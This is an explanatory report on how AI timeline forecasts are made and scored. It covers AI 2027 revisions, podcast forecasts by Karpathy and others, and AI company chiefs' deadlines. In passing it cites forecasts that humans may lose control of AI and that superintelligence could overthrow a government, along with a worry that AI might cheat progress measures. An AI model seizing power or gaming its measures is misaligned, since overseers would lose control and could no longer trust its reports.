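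In its August update, the AI Futures Project made the model less dependent on time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate when coding would be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The methods used different data, but he had guessed the inputs to each, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favored its existing views.

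### Back to 2027

Less than three months later, new evidence departed from the model's predictions. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that METR used a score combining many tests. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on this score, and from October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year. METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

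METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. The AI Futures Project converted this into a speedup from AI of about

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. If METR was right, AI was accelerating research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

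All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone requires more than an Automated Coder. It is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given the milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

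Lifland and colleagues reached these dates partly with simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028. They also filtered the existing model's simulations, keeping only those that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. That estimate relied on a small minority of runs from a model that had just failed a test, although filtering is a standard way to add new evidence. They looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

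The 80% figure is the weakest input. METR labeled it a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out the evidence that growth in training computation could not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR had not ruled out growth in the computation Anthropic uses for experiments. If that computation had grown at twice its usual rate, progress could have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

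Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to doubt the staff polls that he and others had used to explain them. In one poll, Anthropic employees reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. The gap is large enough to cast doubt on the polls, even though the companies may differ and OpenAI's question compared new models with an older one instead of with no AI.

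Tadepalli also objects that faster AI research is not evidence that the resulting AI will master every other kind of work, where data may be harder to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* contains many predictions specific enough to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared them with events and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Some of the results were:

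| Prediction | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The starting score on SWE-bench Verified was 72%, so AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The result for time horizons depends on which curve is used as the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace in a typical simulation that matched the story's dates, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph.

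The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%. Later data raised the authors' estimate to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

They graded most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 as on pace, including that coding agents would work more like employees and that few people would use consumer agents. The scenario was less accurate about mid-2026, when it had China's government merging the country's AI projects. It also overestimated how often Americans would tell pollsters that AI was a major concern. The authors wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of public attention, since AI seemed much more prominent to them. A reader replied that they had this impression because the people around them were unusually interested in AI, and that they should trust the poll more.

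The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, but they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so others can recalculate the averages. A scenario can also match events for a year or two without its ending becoming likely, and the most important predictions in this one are about 2027.

### From the website to the vice president

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. The authors gave talks about it at OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, and a YouTube video about it got millions of views. On May 15, 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat released a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. The transcript, Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), is headed "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

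Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview with the US vice president recorded in Rome, appeared six days later. Vance said he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, Douthat's earlier guest, but had not listened to the podcast. The interview made public that Vance knew the scenario, though he may not have learned of it from the podcast. His remark does not show that the scenario changed any policy. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* recounts that Douthat asked Vance about AI's possible downsides while setting existential risk aside, which steered that part of the conversation away from the scenario's ending.

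The authors had stated their uncertainty in several places. They called the scenario a "best guess" on the website and opened the timelines supplement with a graph of three quite different forecasts. But the supplement had no prominent warning that the dates relied on guessed inputs. Lifland said he hesitated to add one because it might lead people outside the forecasting community to dismiss a model he considered informative.

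The year in *AI 2027*'s title was much easier to repeat than a probability distribution, and it made later revisions look larger than they were. In January 2026 several news articles misreported the team's new dates, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) in response. To reduce confusion, the team also changed its website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default instead of Lifland's.

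In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated the error after it had been corrected, reporting that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and he had spent most of 2026 moving his dates earlier.

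## Podcasts and long interviews: forecasts made in conversation

While a published model shows how its author calculated a date, a long interview lets someone ask the forecaster why they believe it. Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast, sometimes for three hours, and some of their answers have become widely quoted forecasts. One of the best known came in October 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spoke of "a decade".

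### Who is asked, and what

Patel chooses his guests himself. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) introduces three of them as "some of the most insightful AI researchers I know". Some guests return, and every year he interviews Dylan Patel (no relation), the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Choosing guests this way can bring in well-informed people, but it makes an average of their forecasts meaningless. Patel wrote in June 2025 that some guests expected AGI in 2 years and others in 20, so the average would depend on how many from each group he had invited.

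The timeline question also changes from guest to guest. Patel asked Karpathy to defend "the decade of agents", a phrase Karpathy had already used in public. In November 2026, Patel asked two guests how soon they expected "extreme superintelligence", so their answers concern a different event from Karpathy's.

### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving team. Patel begins the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* by asking him why this would be the decade of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and not the year of agents. Karpathy replied that he had been reacting to overconfident predictions in the industry, and that people would be working with agents and improving them for a decade.

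Patel asked what would take so long. Karpathy said an agent should be like an employee or intern, but existing agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well and couldn't remember what people told them. He said it would take "about a decade to work through all of those issues".

Patel then asked, "Why a decade? Why not one year? Why not 50 years?" Karpathy answered that he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me".

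The exchange took about three minutes of an almost two-and-a-half-hour interview. A survey would have recorded "10 years", and readers would not have known that the number wasn't based on a calculation.

Karpathy then described some of the experience behind his intuition. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The project failed because it predated the large language models that later agents needed as a foundation. He thought the field had tried several times to build complete agents too early.

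In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz also identifies the assumption that AI will keep changing at about its past rate. He considers this badly wrong because investment has grown enormously and AI already speeds up AI research.

Judged by the parts of a complete forecast, Karpathy's remark looks like this:

| Part | What Karpathy gave |
|---|---|
| Event | Agents that can work like an employee or intern |
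| Definition | No test for when agents have reached that level |
| Date | About a decade from October 2025 |
| Probability | None |
| Condition | None stated with the date |
| Reasons | Missing abilities, and intuition from experience |

The episode's title includes the word "AGI", but Karpathy did not use it in any of his three answers about the decade. Mowshowitz was unsure whether Karpathy was forecasting useful agents or AGI. Ten years seemed to Mowshowitz a very long time to wait for useful agents but a less strange forecast for AGI, so he thought Karpathy's idea of an agent might be close to AGI. Later in the interview, Karpathy defined AGI as AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.

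The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noticed the same problem in a claim he had accepted himself. The day before, he had agreed that 2025 was the year of agents, but he was using a different definition of "agent", so he and Karpathy could both be right.

### From "about" to "at least"

Fortune's *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025), published four days after the interview's release, reported that Karpathy thought AGI was "at least a decade away". That wording rules out AGI in eight years, which "about a decade" allows. The article also quoted an executive who said that if this interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

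Other versions changed the number or the event. FlowHunt's *The Decade of AI Agents* gave the forecast as 10 to 15 years. The higher figure may have come from Karpathy's mention of his 15 years of experience. The discussion site Hacker News used the headline *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, which is much closer to his words. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that he was frustrated with both extremes in the AI debate and described himself as "overall very bullish on technology".

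Roytburg also quoted one of the harshest remarks without its context. Karpathy had complained that the industry was pretending its work was amazing when "it's slop", and Roytburg presented this as a judgment on progress toward AGI. According to Mowshowitz, Karpathy was talking about "vibe coding", which means having AI write a program from plain-English instructions. AI models had been little help to him with an unusual program he was writing.

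Karpathy used X to clarify his position after the interview. In the passage that Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch quoted, he called his timelines "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with those at a San Francisco AI house party or on his social media feed, but "still quite optimistic" by another comparison. Schwarz took this to mean that he fell between the doomers and the skeptics. Karpathy also wrote that ten years should count as a very bullish timeline for AGI. He thus accepted AGI as the event being forecast, as in Patel's title, but still gave no probability.

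If ten years is five to ten times as long as the partygoers' timelines, they expect AGI in one or two years. Roytburg repeated the multiplier but applied it to "many public predictions". The multiplier doesn't fit the first prediction in the article, Sam Altman's forecast of superhuman AI by 2030, because a decade is only about twice as long as Altman's timeline.

### A version that could be scored

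Someone who wanted to score Karpathy's forecast could rewrite it like this:

*By October 17, 2035, will a company sell an AI agent that most of a panel of 100 employers, after a six-month trial, would rather keep than a competent new office worker at the same cost? Probability: 50%.*

The date is ten years after the episode came out. The comparison with an employee and the question of which one the employer would prefer both come from Karpathy. The panel, the trial period, the cost and the restriction to office work are guesses. The choice of a worker is also uncertain, because Karpathy said "an employee or an intern" and an intern is a much lower standard.

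The 50% is also a guess, and knowing it would not be enough to score the forecast early. Suppose such an agent arrives by October 2028. If Karpathy thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance within ten years implies a chance within three years of

1 − 0.5^(3/10) ≈ 19%

and a Brier score of about 0.66. If he was almost sure that it would take between eight and twelve years, he might have given 1% for the first three, for a score of 0.98. "About a decade" is compatible with both.

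### How Patel's own forecast changed

Patel has also published forecasts of his own. In June 2025, Patel (2025) gave dates at which he would take an even bet, in an essay called *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. His later forecasts came in several forms:

| Date | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | By 2028, AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts | 50% |
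| June 2025 | By 2032, AI can learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% |
| July 2025 | AGI by 2040 | 60% |
| Early 2026, as he later recalled it | Superintelligence is at least the better part of a decade away | None |
| November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years | None |
| November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | None |

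His main reason for doubt in 2025 was that AI models didn't learn on the job. He had spent over 100 hours trying to make them useful for producing his podcast, and rated their work 5 out of 10 on simple language tasks. A human editor who starts at that level improves with feedback, but a model loses most of that feedback when the session ends. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next student.

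Patel made the tax forecast in response to two earlier guests, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who expected AI to do this kind of work by the end of 2026. Patel thought training would be slower because there was little data on computer use and each attempt could take hours. Bricken had also said that even if AI progress stopped, white-collar tasks should be automated within five years. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away in that case. Progress did not stop, so neither of these two claims can be tested.

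Because Patel had put dates on separate abilities, critics could say where they disagreed. Kokotajlo replied that his date for the tax milestone was similar, but he gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to automate coding first and then speed up the research needed to solve the learning problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared Patel's rough date of 2032 but thought existing training methods could come to resemble human learning.

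The show notes for Patel's appearance on the Limitless Podcast give the 60% figure without defining AGI. If AGI there means the same as the 2032 milestone, he was adding only ten percentage points to his probability for the following eight years. That would fit his June argument that AGI will probably come either by about 2030 or much later, because companies cannot keep quadrupling the computation used for training each year.

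In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". AI companies were paying to train their models in skills such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if they were close to an AI that could learn such skills by itself, as people do.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) announced on November 13 that he had changed his mind. He cited METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic had also reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

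Patel considered progress in mathematics the most important evidence. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. About a month before the essay, an OpenAI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was proving theorems without asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research, because companies care whether a method works and don't need a new theory to explain it. He argued that if AI can try huge numbers of ideas and check the results, it can improve AI without developing new theories.

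This is close to the argument Kokotajlo made under Patel's essay 17 months earlier. The essay is not an independent second opinion, because Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped with the research and writing, and the AI Futures Project relied on the same METR study when it changed its forecast dates that month.

Readers also questioned the essay after it was published. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered Cindy Wu, who had objected on X that researchers must first define a measure of progress that AI can't cheat. He pointed to how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Predicting unseen text is a well-tested measure of one stage of training. Patel's own standard in 2025, an AI video editor that understands his preferences after six months, is harder to test quickly, and he conceded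 that GPT-6 still couldn't be his video editor.

His new forecast is bolder than his 2025 forecast but harder to score, because he gives 2030 as a date and "as early as next year" as a plausible alternative without assigning a probability to either.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo give probabilities

Two weeks after the essay, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI research without much more hardware, perhaps achieving ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak and gave the scenario a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

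Erdil also gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He expected AI to be able within a year to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. These forecasts have dates, and several have probabilities, so listeners can check them without guessing what the speaker meant.

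Patel's written summary changed Erdil's first answer, which was 10–20% within three years. The summary gave "around 20%" for an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert "before 2029". Three years from the recording would end in late November 2029, but "before 2029" leaves only about 25 months. If the risk is spread evenly over time, 10–20% in three years becomes about 7–14% in 25 months. Erdil may have been happy with the rounder number, but someone scoring his forecast should use the transcript.

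Guests could also correct the question in conversation. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo said this was not his view. He thought people would probably lose control of AI in a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially, which is a conditional forecast about a different event. In a survey, he could only have answered a badly worded question or skipped it.

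Erdil's forecast appears to have moved much earlier. The first chapter of Patel's April 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which suggests about 2055. A median of 2040 would be 15 years earlier, if both dates refer to the same event.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also gave a precise forecast on the podcast that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano saw a 1 in 3 chance, if there was no slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano, Erdil and Kokotajlo had all spent years working on forecasts of this kind. Guests without that practice may need the host to ask for a probability, and Patel did not ask Karpathy for one.

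### Research interviews

Researchers also use long conversations to study expert opinion, but they choose interviewees more systematically. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates selected 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations, according to the project's website, *Interviews*.

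Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. They had invited 182 people. The methods compare with Patel's as follows:

| | Patel | Gates | Field and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of people | The host decides | Mostly random, from conference submissions | 7 from publications, 8 from workshops, 10 through contacts and recommendations |
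| Questions | Different for each guest | Common script, with some flexibility | Common script, with set definitions |
| Identity | Public | Mostly anonymous | Anonymous |
| Published record | Full transcripts | 83 anonymized transcripts | Quotations and counts |

Gates's group was randomly selected but not fully representative, because people could refuse. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference researchers responded, and thought this favored friendly people who had time to talk or wanted the payment. Gates also varied the script somewhat, and was less likely to ask people whether they might work on AI safety if they had already rejected the arguments for it.

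Gates described "AGI" broadly, with examples such as an AI chief executive or scientist, and asked whether it would ever happen and, if so, when. At some point in the conversation, 75% of interviewees said it would. Of those, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200 years, and 28% were very uncertain. The shares add up to 118% because some people gave more than one answer. On a questionnaire, they would have had to choose one, which would have hidden how unsettled their views were.

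Answers such as "within 50 years", which could mean any year from 2022 to 2072, are much vaguer than Karpathy's estimate of a decade. A sampling plan makes it easier to say whose opinions an interviewer has collected, but the interviewer still has to ask for exact dates and probabilities.

Field and colleagues defined each technical term for participants when it first came up, so participants were less likely to be discussing different events. They also asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. The interviews were anonymous, so employees of AI companies could speak more freely than on a podcast, but readers can't later hold a named person to a forecast. Field and colleagues found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies, but did not produce a combined forecast date.

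Turning conversations into numbers also requires judgment. In the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems most capable of research for themselves. In the results section, half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal. The two figures may come from different methods, because the first author identified themes by reading the transcripts, while an AI system, Claude, sorted answers for the charts.

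An interviewee who doesn't mention a view may still hold it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on another set of interviews, warns that when N people express a view, readers learn only that at least N hold it and think it important enough to raise.

Even small interview studies can identify which developments will come first. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers, who expected near-term automation to focus on coding, from better assistants to agents that work alone. By 2026, AI companies were using coding agents heavily. The interviews did not measure how many other researchers expected this in 2024.

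### Audience and influence

Podcasts reach far more people than research interviews. Roytburg put Patel's following at over a million in October 2025. According to the podcast Triggernometry, *Time* named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI, and he has published a book on the history of AI from 2019 to 2025. At one count, his June 2025 essay had 1,454 likes on the Dwarkesh Podcast website and the Karpathy episode had 339. These figures leave out people who watched on YouTube.

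All of this measures attention, and there is very little evidence on whether listeners changed their forecasts. One listener wrote in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) that the interview had moved them "towards slightly longer timelines" because Karpathy had convinced them that hard problems remained. No published survey seems to have asked a podcast audience for forecast dates before and after an episode.

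The closest measurement of how podcasts affect listeners comes from Gates, who contacted interview participants again five to six months after their interviews. Of those followed up, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said the interview had led them to take new action at work. A podcast would probably affect listeners less, because these participants discussed arguments about AI risk one to one. The results are also self-reported, and there was no comparison group.

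A large audience also does not ensure that anyone checks the forecasts. Todd could score superforecasters, researchers and company heads only because their predictions were specific enough to compare with events. Anyone trying to score podcast guests in a similar way would have to leave out people like Karpathy or guess what they meant.

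## Predictions by the heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies define their terms no more carefully than podcast guests do, but they often give a deadline. Several of those deadlines had passed by December 2026. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months".

### Five deadlines that have passed

The table contains public statements by heads of AI companies about what AI can do or how much people use it, all with deadlines before December 2026. Three come from one event, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The table leaves out many other statements that would qualify and includes none by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, so it can't show how often predictions across the industry are correct.

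| Speaker | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, late 2024 | AI will be more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong, unless a few tests are enough |
| Amodei, March 10, 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 10, 2025 | Wrong for software in general, about right for Anthropic |
| Amodei, same event | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 10, 2026 | Not true of software in general, but he only said "may" |
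| Amodei, same event | Anthropic's models "may actually hit" its third danger level | End of 2025 | Anthropic applied that level's safeguards in May 2025 |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI will have an "automated research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI says it succeeded |

Musk's deadline passed without an AI that could do everything a good employee does at a computer. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing only 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, unless someone stepped in to help. Beating the best humans in one contest, as DeepSeek's model had done in the Putnam mathematics competition by November 2025, does not meet Musk's standard. If it did, the chess computer Deep Blue would have met it in the 1990s. Gizmodo reports that Musk also put the chance of AI exceeding all human beings combined by 2030 at "100%". If that doesn't happen, his forecast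 will get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

Amodei gave his 90% figure in an answer about jobs, and the interviewer did not ask which code he meant. If he meant all software, he was wrong. Anthropic's own research on coding agents looked at projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store their code, and found that the share with signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. That share must therefore have been below half soon after his deadline. It does not directly measure how much code AI writes, because programmers can paste in a chatbot's code without leaving such signs, but it is hard to reconcile with 90%. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that tracks public AI forecasts, puts AI's share of production code at 27–41%, based mainly on evidence from 2025.

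If Amodei meant code at Anthropic, his prediction was about right. He said in October 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the code there and at some other companies.

Even if AI writes 90% of code, programmers' work could change in very different ways. A programmer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 10 and leave 90 to AI, or might still write 100 while AI adds another 900. AI has taken over most of the programmer's old work in the first case and none of it in the second.

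Amodei's next prediction uses the word "may", so it can never be wrong, and it should not earn him credit for the one after it either. Anthropic's third danger level covers models that could guide an unskilled person through work on biological or chemical weapons that would otherwise take something like a PhD. Anthropic applied the matching safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution and had not determined that the model needed them.

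In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is reasonable for the overall trend, which he was describing, but almost any miss on a forecast of three to six months would fall within it.

Calculating a hit rate from verdicts like these requires deciding which predictions to count. The AI Prophecy Index, which covers three outside forecasters instead of company heads, counts only predictions that have come out right or wrong. This can make the hit rate too high at first because, as with the expert panel's long-range forecasts, a prediction that something will happen by a certain date can be proved right before that date but can't be proved wrong until it passes. Suppose someone makes ten predictions of what AI will do by the end of 2028, of which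 three come true by 2026 and two more by the deadline. Their hit rate is 100% in 2026 and 50% at the end of 2028.

The verdicts can also be generous. The index, which uses AI to help with its assessments, counts as confirmed a prediction that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. It based this on the combined revenue of the entire cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which also rent out computers for ordinary websites and databases.

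### The same forecast in speech and in writing

Four days before Amodei's talk, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House a formal submission on AI policy. It defines "powerful AI" by four properties:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.
- It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work.
- It can work through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed.
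- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and other machines through digital connections.

This is a far better definition than most spoken forecasts come with. The date is less clear, because Anthropic and Amodei gave several versions of it within about two months:

| Where | Wording | Latest date allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei at Davos, January 2025 | "By 2026 or 2027, we will have" such systems | End of 2027 |
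| Submission, main forecast | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None |
| Submission, introduction | "will be built during this Administration" | January 20, 2029 |
| Anthropic's web summary | "we expect" them "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 |
| Amodei's talk, March 10 | "two years, three years, maybe four years" | March 2029 |

The formal document is more cautious than the speeches in some places but not in others. Its main forecast gives only an earliest date, which someone could accept while thinking 2035 more likely, but its introduction states without any hedge that powerful AI will arrive within four years. Anthropic's web summary then changed "could emerge as soon as" to "we expect". Amodei was most careful in his talk, where he put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent" and said progress might stop within months, in which case people would laugh at him for ten years.

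If Amodei spread his 75% evenly over the period from two to four years after his talk, he was giving about a 30% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 and 2% by the end of March 2027. But readers of the web summary would have thought Anthropic considered early 2027 more likely than not.

Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* changed the forecast again, reporting that Amodei expected such systems to "reach consumers" as early as 2026. The submission forecast only that the systems would exist, not that they would be deployed.

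By early December 2026, it was still unclear whether the forecast would come true. AI had proved famous theorems, but Anthropic's definition requires Nobel-level ability in most disciplines, including biology. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human help. This is some way short of working for weeks, but the definition allows the AI to ask for feedback, so needing help does not always count as failure.

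A vaguer forecast in the submission was more accurate. Anthropic anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, it restricted access to its Mythos model because the model's hacking ability had improved sharply.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman's two deadlines, for an AI research intern in September 2026 and an automated AI researcher in March 2028, were targets rather than forecasts. An organization can sensibly set a target that it has only a 30% chance of meeting, so a target doesn't show what the organization believes will happen. When Altman announced the deadlines, he warned that OpenAI might totally fail to meet them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* nevertheless describes him as "predicting" both systems.

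A company can also make itself more likely to meet its own target by moving people and computers to the project, and it usually decides whether it has succeeded. Its target is therefore poor evidence of what independent observers would expect, though it is decent evidence of what the company is spending its money on.

A company can set a target and also forecast whether it will meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal, set in February 2026, of becoming as good at finding weaknesses in its safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Anthropic gave a target date of January 1, 2027, described how it would check the result, and stated "moderate confidence" of success. It reported finishing in October. Readers learn more from a stated confidence level than from a date alone, even when the level is not a number.

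In *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the intern target. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live objected in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

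But *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the intern in March as handling tasks that take a person a few days, so OpenAI did not invent the definition at the last minute. According to the AI Prophecy Index, the original plan was also for the intern to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, but the definition leaves this out.

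Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned how heavily its researchers used AI. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of "effort" for every workday of human labor. This figure measures running time, with 24 hours counted as three eight-hour workdays. A researcher who kept one agent running around the clock would therefore almost reach the average, regardless of how useful the agent's work was. OpenAI repeated the figure in *The work now within reach*, a post about customers spending more as they find more value in AI.

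Success rates are a closer measure of what the definition requires. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, where it could establish the outcome. The rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published a second report on November 18, with separate figures for tasks that agents completed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these:

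| Task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% from August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% from August to mid-October |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, which alone could produce a large rise. At the success rates in the table, agents would complete 52% of their tasks if half were monitoring and half were serving code. If researchers noticed what agents were good at and made monitoring 80% of the tasks, agents would complete 68% without any of them having improved.

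Whether OpenAI met its target depends mostly on the required success rate, which its definition does not specify. A system that finishes one in five tasks lasting a few days "can" carry out such tasks, and human interns need help too, so OpenAI has a fair claim under its own wording. An employer who expected an intern to finish most assignments alone would disagree. OpenAI itself said that "humans are still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

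The 2028 target is harder to check because OpenAI describes the automated researcher only as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. The date is not especially early by the standards of late 2026. The AI Futures Project, which does not sell AI, expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and that is probably a harder milestone.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

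Employees of AI companies also have expectations about AI. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the responding staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. More than half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least four fifths of their work.

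The 91% is the share of staff who said yes, not the probability they assigned to the discovery. Suppose people said yes if they thought the discovery more likely than not, and the probabilities within each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Average probabilities of 70% among staff and 46% among the public would then produce the published results. The 52-point gap between the groups' answers could therefore reflect a 24-point difference in their average probabilities.

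"Nobel-level" is also ambiguous. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so people could disagree about whether the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts. AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* reports a similar prediction from May 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected AI to work with humans on a prize-winning discovery within 12 months. The Nobel committees often wait many years to reward a discovery, so it may be impossible to confirm his prediction by May 2027. On a loose reading, it had already come true, since Hassabis shared the 2024 chemistry prize for an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins.

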